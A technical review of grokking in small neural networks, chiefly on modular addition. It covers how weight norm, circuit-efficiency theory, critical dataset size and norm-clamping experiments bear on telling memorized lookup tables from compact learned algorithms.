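# Complexity and compression measures for telling memorized lookup tables from compact algorithms in neural networks

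## A stored table and a rule that fit the same data

A neural network can fit its training data by storing the answer to each example or by computing a rule that also gives the right answers on new inputs. Researchers try to tell which a network has done with complexity and compression measures, which are numbers calculated mostly from its weights. These measures are based on the idea that a list of answers gets longer with every example and a rule does not, so a network that holds a rule should be smaller in some sense.

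Four such measures matter most here. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights. Effective rank is roughly how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. Description length is the number of bits needed to write a model down. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the set of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller.

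A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input and scores every possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The loss measures how far those scores are from the right answers. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights slightly at each step, using only the examples in a training set. The experimenter keeps other examples back as a test set, and accuracy on those shows whether the network has learned anything that applies beyond its training examples. A lookup solution stores the answer to each training example, so its size grows with the number of examples. A compact algorithm is a rule that gives correct answers on unseen inputs and doesn't grow in this way.

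### Modular addition and grokking

The standard test case is modular addition, which takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, a common choice, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so it can't use the number's digits. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) likened the task to a Sudoku.

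In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered nearly all its training questions correctly before step 1,000. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get those questions right. They used the name "grokking" for generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data.

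In such a run, the memorization step is the first step at which training accuracy is near perfect, and the grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) and *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) both use thresholds of 99% for training accuracy and 95% for test accuracy.

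In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a single run in which a one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the table for p = 113, about 3,830 questions. The network had memorized them by roughly step 1,400, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps afterward. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network's internals and established that a general rule was forming between steps 1,400 and 9,400, which the training and test accuracy curves did not reveal. Then the test loss suddenly dropped, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, and by about step 14,000 the network had lost most of what it had memorized.

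The length of the delay varies widely. The 29 transformers that grokked in Mehendale and Chopra's main experiment, on addition modulo 97, differed only in their random seed. All of them memorized their training questions within 250 steps, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Kataria tested 384 settings of a simpler kind of network and found delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Doubling the training data made the onset come about four times sooner, while doubling the width of the network made it come only 1.2 times sooner.

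Grokking does not always happen. With enough of the table to train on, the networks of Nanda and colleagues improved on training and test questions together. Without weight decay (a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step) or some similar restraint, they never grokked. Power and colleagues tried one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, that their networks only ever memorized, even with 95% of the table in the training set. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, regard it as a sign of badly regularized training, which is probably fair. Grokking is useful to researchers because it separates memorization from generalization, which normally overlap. With the same architecture and training set, a network that has only memorized at step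 2,000 generalizes at step 14,000, and a complexity measure ought to give different values at those two steps.

The rule these networks arrive at is not the one children learn. Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly round a circle, so that a becomes the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency: it says how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. Adding numbers now means adding angles, and the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with a school identity,

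cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and its partner for the sine. To read off the answer, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35. The main network of Nanda and colleagues adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high at all five.

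### The size of the table

Storing one of 113 equally likely answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, so the table needs that many bits times the number of answers, taking the questions as given. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses essentially the same calculation. The rule takes 20 bytes in Python, `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113`, and might take a few dozen in a wordier language.

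| Share of the table in the training set | Answers to store | Stored answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,554 | 2.2 kilobytes | 20 bytes |
| 30% | 3,831 | 3.3 kilobytes | 20 bytes |
| 50% | 6,385 | 5.4 kilobytes | 20 bytes |
| 100% | 12,769 | 10.9 kilobytes | 20 bytes |

With a 20% training set, which DeMoss and colleagues use for addition, the stored answers are about a hundred times longer than the rule. The full table is more than five hundred times longer. At p = 1,009, the full table takes about 1.27 megabytes, while the program is only one digit longer than before. DeMoss and colleagues point out that a lookup table achieves no compression because, although it removes all uncertainty about the data, it is exactly as long as the information it replaces.

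The 20-byte figure understates the rule's length, because Python has the meaning of numerals built in and the network does not. Specifying which of 113 arbitrary symbols stands for which number takes up to log₂(113!) bits, about 77 bytes. The rule is still far shorter than the table with this addition, whose size depends on p, not on how many questions the network trained on.

Researchers cannot compare the table with the program directly, because they have only the network's weights. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained has about 226,000 weights, which take up about 900 kilobytes at 32 bits each, roughly 80 times the size of the full table. The file is the same length before training, after memorization and after grokking, so a measure has to detect a difference of a few kilobytes within it.

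A memorizing network also differs from a table in some ways. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of an image classifier on the same randomly assigned labels. The copies agreed on the training images and disagreed on new ones, with growing confidence, as one would expect if each had filled a table's blank cells arbitrarily. But they did not store their examples independently. The number of times a network had to be trained on each image fell as the training set grew, from about 59 with 3,125 images to 36 with 50,000 according to the fitted curve, although no random label carries information about another. The table comparison does hold for size, since larger sets of random labels needed wider networks.

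### Three meanings of complexity

Writers on this subject use "complexity" for at least three things, and an argument that slides from one to another can go badly wrong.

One thing to measure is the complexity of the function the network computes. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. DeMoss and colleagues illustrate it with two strings of equal length. A short program can print a long run of ones, while a random string has no description much shorter than itself. For modular addition, the output is the full grid of 12,769 predictions. After grokking, a one-line program can produce the network's grid. After memorization alone, the grid contains thousands of wrong answers with no useful pattern, and its shortest description may be kilobytes long. The two networks give identical answers to the training questions, so their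 grids differ only in the cells outside the training set. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and compression gives only an upper bound.

Another measure is the complexity of the stored weights, meaning the number of bits needed to write down their particular values. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some take many more bits than others. Training starts from random weights, and much of that randomness can survive training without affecting any answer. A network with a very simple function can therefore have weights that look like noise.

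The last is the capacity of the architecture, the most that a network of this shape could store under any setting of its weights. Experimenters estimate it by training on random labels until no more will fit. Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per weight in their small transformers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 for language models in the GPT family. These rates may not carry over to other networks. At either rate, though, the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had room for the entire addition table (its capacity would be 22 kilobytes at the lower rate and 102 at the higher), yet it learned the rule.

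So a network's capacity doesn't show whether it has stored a table or learned a rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made this case with image classifiers. The same architectures fitted both true and random labels, and changing the labels left much of the training process largely unaffected. Song and Ye add that small transformers with ample capacity to memorize often generalize immediately. They attribute this to small networks taking longer to memorize the data than to find the rule.

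Even the complexity of the function does not predict what training will find, so a preference for short descriptions cannot fully explain what networks learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports experiments with cellular automata, rows of binary cells that update according to their neighbours. One rule depends only on whether the number of ones among three cells is odd. An eight-line table specifies it completely, yet the networks fitted smaller training sets and rarely generalized. Conversely, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorize the links of a graph. The networks built a map of the graph's overall layout even where that map was no more compact than a plain list of links.

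### Ranking, dating and certifying

A measure could be used for any of three purposes. It could rank two trained networks by how likely each is to have the rule. It could identify when a network switches between the table and the rule during training. Or it could establish that a single network computes a rule, without comparing it to another network or to earlier points in its training.

Ranking is the easiest, at least when the two networks share an architecture and a task, because leftover noise inflates both numbers by a similar amount and only the difference matters. Dating has the same advantage, since it compares a network with its own past, but many quantities drift during training whether or not the network ever generalizes. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely a network's weights resemble pure waves, a seemingly ideal sign of the angle-adding rule. The number rose before the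 onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did and in five simpler networks that they had trained on shuffled labels. Networks like these, which memorize without generalizing, serve as negative controls, and a dating claim made without them is weak.

Certifying that a network has learned a rule rather than a table requires an absolute cut-off for compactness, and it is hard to see how to set one. Networks that compute the same rule can differ widely in compactness. In Mehendale and Chopra's work, the transformers concentrate their input weights on about four frequencies, while the simpler networks spread theirs over some 45 of the 48 available. A threshold based on the transformers would exclude the simpler networks, even though both kinds answer every test question correctly.

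Test accuracy often shows whether a network has stored a table or learned a rule, without any complexity measure, but only if one knows what the network trained on. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained most of their networks on the complete table for p = 23, all 529 input pairs. This left nothing to test on, so a stored table would have scored as well as the rule. They had to look at the weights to see that each hidden unit had converged to a single frequency.

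Inspecting a network's internals can also mislead if the inspection method already contains the answer. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a deliberately crude predictor for p = 113, a table that stores the 3,830 training answers and outputs zero for everything else. It gets 79 of the 8,939 unseen questions right, or 0.88%, which is what guessing would give. The experiment then passes the table's outputs through a filter of a kind meant to isolate the addition rule. This filter does the addition itself, because it replaces the output for each question with the average over all questions that have the same sum. Every sum occurs at least once in the training set, so every average points to the correct answer, and the table now scores 100%.

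## Why memorizing should need larger weights

The simplest of the four measures is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A theoretical argument suggests that it should be larger in a network that stores answers than in one that computes a rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this argument in the most detail and tested it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

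### Circuit efficiency

Training with weight decay lowers the sum of two quantities. One is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for networks that choose among answers. For a single question it equals

log(1 + Σ exp(wrong score − right score)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. This never quite reaches zero, so it goes on falling as the right answer's lead grows, even when the network already answers every training question correctly. With 113 possible answers and a lead of 5 over each wrong one, the loss is 0.56. With a lead of 10 it is 0.005. Larger weights give larger leads, so the loss alone would push the weights upward without end.

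The other quantity is the weight-decay penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm of the weights and shrinks them. Training settles where the two balance.

Suppose the network contains two circuits, internal mechanisms that each turn a question into scores. One looks up stored answers, the other computes the rule, and the network adds their scores. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. Strengthening the more efficient circuit while weakening the other keeps the lead constant and reduces the penalty, so training keeps doing this long after the network answers every training question correctly. If the rule is the more efficient circuit, the table's contribution to the scores on test questions gradually shrinks, and the network starts giving the rule's correct answers instead of the table's wrong ones.

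Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn than the table. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could change. When the table needed twice the norm of the rule and the rule developed slowly, test loss fell after a long delay. It never fell when the rule was less efficient than the table, and it fell without delay when both developed at the same speed.

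They also proved that the optimal arrangement uses only the most efficient circuit if scores grow at least as fast as the square of the weights, but keeps both circuits if scores grow more slowly. At the growth rate used in the simulation, a circuit with half the norm of its rival ends up eight times as strong.

### The critical dataset size

The simulation assumes that the rule is more efficient, which needs a separate argument. If the network already answers a new training example correctly, its weights can stay as they are. Otherwise they have to change to fit the example, which on average increases their norm. A table needs such a change for almost every new example, but a rule rarely does because it already covers nearly all of them.

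Suppose that, for a given lead, each stored answer adds a to the squared norm, while the rule adds b however many examples there are. A table of D examples then adds aD, which equals b at the critical dataset size, D = b/a. With the invented values a = 2 and b = 3,000, the critical size is 1,500 examples. At 500 examples, the table adds 1,000, a third as much as the rule. At 3,831 examples, the size of the training set used by Nanda and colleagues, it adds 7,662, about two and a half times as much as the rule.

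Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it should not move the crossing point. A task may also have too few examples to reach that point. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible examples, and if b/a were larger than that, the table would always have the smaller penalty. A constant penalty per example is surely too simple, since Attri and Guth found that networks do not store examples independently, but the argument holds as long as the table's total penalty keeps rising until it exceeds b.

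Varma and colleagues measured the weight norms of one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They produced pure memorizers by training on random answers. To produce networks that relied on the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the output scores came from the wave pattern that the angle-adding rule produces. At equal output scores, the memorizers' norm rose with the number of training examples while the rule-based networks' norm stayed flat, as predicted. However, the results varied considerably between random seeds. The memorizers' norms ranged much more widely, and the most efficient memorizers had lower norms than networks that used the rule, so a low norm does not prove that a network has learned a rule, even at equal scores.

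The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. If training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, the table needs smaller weights than the rule and should return. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they answered every question correctly, then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain size, accuracy on the removed questions fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They named this "ungrokking". It began at almost the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, and most of the other tasks they tried gave similar results. This is the most persuasive evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old material when they train on something new, but these networks continued training only on examples they already answered correctly.

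Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy long after memorizing their training sets. One run with 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million passes through its training set. Then its norm dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%.

The critical size is less definite than b/a implies. Varma and colleagues got about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples when training started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when it started from a network that had already learned the rule. They concluded that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

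Training time also affects whether a network generalizes. Liu and colleagues put the minimum for the same task at about 25% of the table, and Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, likewise saw no grokking at or below 25% in ordinary training. The run that succeeded with 12% needed roughly 18 million passes. When a network fails to generalize, its dataset may be below the critical size or it may need more training, and the theory does not predict how much. More data usually speeds up generalization, but *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* cites parity tasks on which networks generalized from a small dataset and failed to learn a larger one in the time allowed.

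The threshold also varies with the task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights to compute (ab + cd) mod M, where each input is a digit. With 10% of the possible inputs, all three runs succeeded at M = 7 and all five failed at M = 10. With 40%, every run succeeded at both. This would make sense if the weights needed for the rule grew faster with M than those needed for storing the examples, but on a smaller task with 30% of the inputs, all ten runs succeeded at M = 6 and none did at M = 5.

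Ootani also found that the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero. This makes the claim that the critical size is independent of weight decay hard to check with limited compute. It doesn't refute the claim, which concerns networks trained to convergence.

The theory's biggest gap is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the basic training procedure, has an effect similar to weight decay's, but they call their explanation incomplete. Singh and colleagues report networks that generalized while their weight norm was growing, with help from another network that already had the rule.

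### A favourable range of norms

In "Omnigrok", an earlier account that did not involve competing circuits, Liu and colleagues proposed that the solutions that generalize mostly lie in a shell at a certain distance from zero in weight space, which they called the "Goldilocks zone". They fixed this distance, the weight norm, found the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss, and repeated this for many norms. Plotted against the norm, training loss was roughly L-shaped, high at small norms and then flat near zero. Test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at intermediate norms.

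In this account, a network that starts with large weights finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. The loss there is almost flat, so weight decay is all that moves the network, shrinking the norm exponentially. Starting from norm w₀, it reaches the favourable norm w_c after a time of about

ln(w₀/w_c) / γ,

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay should double the wait. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation in transformers learning modular addition, over about two orders of magnitude. In the same kind of network, the norm rose during memorization and then fell below its initial value as the network generalized.

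Their explanation of why memorizing takes a larger weight norm resembles the later efficiency argument. If a network represents the numbers 0 to p − 1 in a disorderly way, its later layers must classify on the order of p² separate pairs. With an orderly representation, they handle only about p cases, and smaller weights suffice.

The U shape means that a norm can be too small as well as too large. Liu and colleagues describe the shape as common rather than universal. A network also probably does not have to reach the favourable range to grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed at various values, and their networks grokked at every value, but later at higher ones.

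### The smallest norm that fits the data

A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly with infinitely many weight settings, which together form a zero-loss set. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that once a network reaches this set, weak weight decay moves it along the set in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest.

The smallest case has two weights and one training example. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains only on 1 + 1 = 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), which is right for 1 + 1 but gives 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1). This reduces the norm from 2 to 1.41, and the model now adds any two numbers correctly. In Musat's runs, fitting the training example took around ten steps and the move to (1,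 1) took a few hundred.

Near the zero-loss set, the loss decreases most steeply in a direction that points almost straight back toward the set. The loss therefore corrects any drift away from the set but has almost no effect on movement along it, so weight decay drives that movement.

The proof requires squared-error loss, a network that is a smooth function of its weights, and at least as many weights as output values to fit. It also assumes that the network has already fitted its data, that the training steps are infinitely small, and that the weight decay approaches zero. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues violates several of these conditions. It uses cross-entropy loss and a non-smooth activation function, and it has 226,000 weights for about 433,000 output values (3,831 examples with 113 scores each).

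Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir independently proved a similar result in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), where the slow stage begins after a time of about 1/λ for weight decay λ. They also exclude classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would grow forever. The efficiency argument therefore relies on a loss that always favours larger scores, while the proofs rely on one with fixed targets, so neither proves the other even though both support the same conclusion.

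A smaller norm also doesn't guarantee better answers, as Boursier and colleagues point out. The two-weight model succeeds because ordinary addition gives both numbers equal weight. If the true rule were "double the second number", the same training example would take the model to the correct weights, (0, 2), and weight decay would then move it to (1, 1).

On modular addition, at least, reducing the norm seems to lead to the rule. Musat simulated the first layer of a two-layer network for p = 37 and set the second layer at every step to the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, so training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, by which time the first layer had arranged the numbers in circles. The simulation used a non-smooth activation function, which suggests that the result holds somewhat beyond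 its formal conditions.

### Complexity penalties outside neural networks

If grokking comes from a slow reduction in complexity after a quick fit, it shouldn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) looked for it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict outputs for new inputs from their similarity to known inputs. They trained both kinds of model to minimize an error term plus a complexity penalty, and both generalized only after a delay. When they removed the penalty, the delay disappeared in linear regression and in Gaussian process classification.

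The linear example is rather contrived, with two training points, three misleading extra inputs and starting weights that almost ignore the useful input. The Gaussian process results are harder to interpret, because training also changes the baseline against which the penalty measures complexity, so complexity values from different times may not be comparable. In a simpler Gaussian process with two adjustable settings, Miller and colleagues could map the whole landscape. They found delayed generalization when training began at low error and high complexity, but no sign of a spherical favourable zone.

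### The same function with a different norm

These arguments concern the smallest norm with which a network can do something, but the norm an experimenter measures can be much larger. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x), so multiplying the weights and biases going into a ReLU layer by c and the weights coming out of it by 1/c doesn't change the network's outputs.

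Take a network with one weight on each side of the ReLU, both equal to 1. An input of 3 gives an output of 3, and the norm is √2, or 1.41. With c = 10 the weights become 10 and 0.1. The input becomes 30 and then 3 again, but the norm is now 10. In general, if the two layers have squared norms A and B, rescaling changes the total to

c²A + B/c².

This can be as large as one likes. Its minimum is 2√(AB), which it reaches when the two layers have equal norms.

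Weight decay pushes the layers toward that balance, because rebalancing lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The norm is therefore more meaningful after long training with weight decay than early in training or without weight decay. Part of any fall in norm between memorization and generalization could also come from rebalancing, which doesn't change what the network computes.

There are other ways to change the norm without changing any answer. Liu and colleagues note that one can add weights that do nothing. Truong and colleagues observe that layer normalization, which resets a network's internal signals to a standard size, also weakens the connection between the norm and the function. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases doubles the norm and quadruples all the scores, but the same answer still has the highest score. A network that uses the rule can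 therefore have a larger norm than one that uses a table if its scores are larger, which is why Varma and colleagues compared norms only between networks with similar scores.

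## Experiments that control the weight norm

In most grokking runs with weight decay, the weight norm falls between memorization and generalization. Kataria recorded it in 20 runs from the 384-setting sweep, 14 of which had a real delay before generalizing. The norm fell in all 14, to a median of 42% of its value at memorization. Its value at memorization barely correlated with when the network grokked (rank correlation 0.06). Kataria reports that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but gives no figure for this, and an appendix lists the claim as a prediction.

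These trajectories are weak evidence that the falling norm causes generalization. Every setting in the sweep used weight decay, which tends to lower the norm whether or not the network learns a rule, and Kataria gives no trajectories for networks that never grokked. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) does include networks that never grokked. With a weight decay of 0.01, the squared norm fell by 19% after memorization and none of the ten networks grokked. With 0.1, it fell by 86% and all ten did. Experimenters have to set the norm directly to find out whether the norm itself matters.

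### A consistent norm in free training

Some experiments suggest that networks grok when their weight norm reaches a particular value. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that the norm at the onset of grokking varied by 14.5% across five networks of the same width. Networks with two different activation functions had the same norm at onset, even though one took 6.9 times as long to reach it.

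Truong and colleagues found much less variation. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition and defined the onset of grokking as the point where test accuracy reached 90%. At p = 59, the weight norm at onset was between 54.8 and 56.4 for every training set from 30% to 65% of the table. At every modulus they tried, it varied by only 1 to 2% with the size of the training set. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm at onset stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

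The value varies with the task and the weight decay. It fell from about 63 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 3, and it grew from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. But for a given task and weight decay, it looks very much like a threshold.

### Holding the norm fixed

If the norm had to fall to a threshold before a network could generalize, a network held above the threshold would never grok. Truong and colleagues tested this by clamping the norm. After every training step, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor to return the norm to a chosen value. Training could still change the weights relative to one another, but not their norm. The clamped networks had the same starting weights and training questions as the unclamped ones.

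The networks grokked at whatever norm the experimenters chose, but they took much longer at higher norms. These are the median times for p = 59, where unclamped networks grok at a norm of about 54.6:

| Held norm | Relative to the usual norm | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to grok, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
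| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over most of this range, the grokking time T grows exponentially with the held norm:

T ∝ exp(αρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. A single exponent α of about 7.5 fitted four moduli from 41 to 71, with an R² of 0.996. At that value, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual size slightly more than doubles the wait.

The fit is less impressive than its R² suggests, because it uses five adjustable numbers (α and one constant for each modulus) to match 12 medians. When each modulus is fitted separately, α falls steadily from 7.9 at p = 41 to 7.1 at p = 71. Truong and colleagues attribute this decline to noise, but later experiments in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) imply values of about 7.6 at p = 59 and 6.2 at p = 97, so the exponent probably does decline as the task gets larger.

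A brief change in the weight norm has little effect on grokking time. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 70% and 130% of the usual norm, and then let training continue freely. The optimizer soon returned the norm to its usual path, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting from smaller weights made no lasting difference either.

To separate the effect of the norm's value from that of the constant rescaling, Truong continued training from a single saved state, after memorization but before grokking. At p = 59, networks clamped at their current norm took another 7,200 steps to grok, and networks clamped 15% higher took about 24,200. Both groups were rescaled the same way at every step, so the difference must come from the norm.

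The clamp also cancels weight decay almost exactly, since weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion and the clamp scales them all back up. The clamped networks generalized without any fall in norm. This is compatible with circuit efficiency, because at a fixed total norm, the circuit that gives the right answer a larger logit margin per unit of norm also gives a lower loss. Minimizing the loss therefore favours that circuit even without weight decay.

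Holding the norm below its usual value has about the same effect as stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues argue that the slow runs at high norms are different because no weight-decay setting would produce norms that high. But they compared the clamp only with weight decays of 1 and above, and they report a norm at onset of about 63 for a weight decay of 0.3, the same as with the clamp at 1.15. They also found that weaker weight decay reproduced the delay on another task, sparse parity (whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd).

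### Where the exponential law fails

The law fails at both low and high norms. At p = 31, networks held at 85% of their usual norm memorized the training set but did not grok in the time allowed, perhaps because the rule needs some minimum norm. At ρ = 1.30, networks grokked in only 71% of the predicted time at p = 59 and 39% at p = 41. Truong and colleagues concluded that a high norm delays grokking but doesn't prevent it, at least in the range they tested.

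Rounding errors make that conclusion doubtful. Truong repeated the p = 59 experiment at ρ = 1.25 with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit networks had grokked at about step 25,400. The 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000, although the exponential law predicts about 26,000. At such high norms, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of some correct answers to exactly 1, which removes those examples from the gradient. This affected 31% of the training examples, and Truong thinks it produced a spurious early transition. The faster grokking at ρ = 1.30 may have the same cause, and a high enough norm may prevent grokking altogether.

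### Attention and layer normalization

Truong and colleagues also clamped the weight norm of a one-layer attention model without layer normalization. It grokked after 718 steps at 85% of its usual norm, 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 115%. The number of steps grew as about the 15th power of the norm, twice the exponent for the simpler network, although this estimate rests on only three points. If training had stopped at 30,000 steps, the slowest networks would have counted as failures to grok.

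With layer normalization added, the total norm at onset now varied by 15 to 17% with the size of the training set, and clamping any one group of weights roughly doubled the delay at most. Since the normalization undoes any change in signal size, the weights before it can grow or shrink with little effect on the output. The final matrix turns the last normalized signal into scores, so changing its size does change the output. Its norm at onset still varied by only 3 to 5%.

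Truong and colleagues use this contrast to reconcile the threshold reports with evidence that the norm doesn't matter. They propose that the norm determines how fast a network groks if it sets the scale of the network's outputs, and has little influence otherwise. The consistent norm in free training would then be the value that weight decay has reached by the time the network groks.

### Grokking while the norm rises

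Several researchers have produced grokking while the norm was growing. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, started from Liu and colleagues' setup for inducing grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The setup uses 1,000 training images and unusually large starting weights. Golechha added a small term to the loss that rewarded larger weights, and left weight decay on. The norm kept rising, and the network still generalized after a delay.

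The reward was the squared norm multiplied by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a coefficient found by manual search. It could outweigh weight decay because the optimizer divides each gradient by its recent size, which greatly amplifies the reward's small, steady gradient once the rest of the gradient has almost vanished. Golechha concluded that weight norms correlate with grokking but don't cause it, and proposed other measures, including weight entropy. The experiment refutes the idea that the norm has to fall for a network to grok, but it doesn't show how fast the same network would have grokked at a lower norm. On a set of film reviews, the norm fell as usual.

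On MNIST, too, the outcome depends on the setup. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that with 200 images and cross-entropy loss, generalization came entirely from the falling norm. It also argues that changes in the norm are not always necessary.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute weights, which favours setting many weights to zero. Another was the sum of the singular values (how much a matrix stretches space along each of its independent directions), which favours low rank. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay before generalization. With the absolute-weight penalty, the Euclidean norm rose even as the network generalized.

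The two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates why this can happen. Suppose again that the true rule is "double the second number", but the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 4. Of all the weights that fit, the correct ones, (0, 2), have the smallest sum of absolute values, 2. Their norm is also 2, but (0.8, 1.6) fits equally well with a norm of 1.79, so weight decay again leads to the wrong rule.

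Notsawo and colleagues found the same problem in larger linear models that had fewer training examples than weights and only a few nonzero true weights. Under weight decay, the test error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, much as in grokking, but the models never found the right solution. A sudden improvement that coincides with a falling norm therefore does not prove that a model has learned the rule.

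Singh and colleagues provide the clearest case of a rising norm on modular arithmetic without weight decay. They first trained a teacher network on sums modulo 113 until it grokked. A student network then learned sums modulo 107, partly by matching the probabilities the teacher gave to each answer. Without weight decay, the student's norm rose continuously, yet it generalized even when trained on 20% of the table. A network trained on 30% of the table with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps. Singh and colleagues argue that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. Their results show that a network can represent the rule while its norm grows, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would learn the rule without a teacher.

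### The effective learning rate

The norm also affects how much each training step changes a network. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, consider this more important than the norm itself. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged, as layer normalization makes roughly true. Then only the direction of the weights matters. The commonly used Adam optimizer takes steps of about the same length however large the gradient is, so each step turns the weights by an angle roughly proportional to

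η / ‖W‖,

where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ the norm. Lyle and colleagues call this ratio the effective learning rate. A step of length 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by only about 3. For plain gradient descent the ratio is η / ‖W‖², because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. In this account, weight decay helps because it makes the remaining steps count for more.

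Lyle and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. Without layer normalization, networks whose weight norm could vary needed strong weight decay to generalize quickly and consistently. Networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their starting norm generalized quickly and consistently without strong weight decay. In other runs, they trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then increased it. Increasing it to 0.01 triggered grokking, but increasing it to 0.001 did not.

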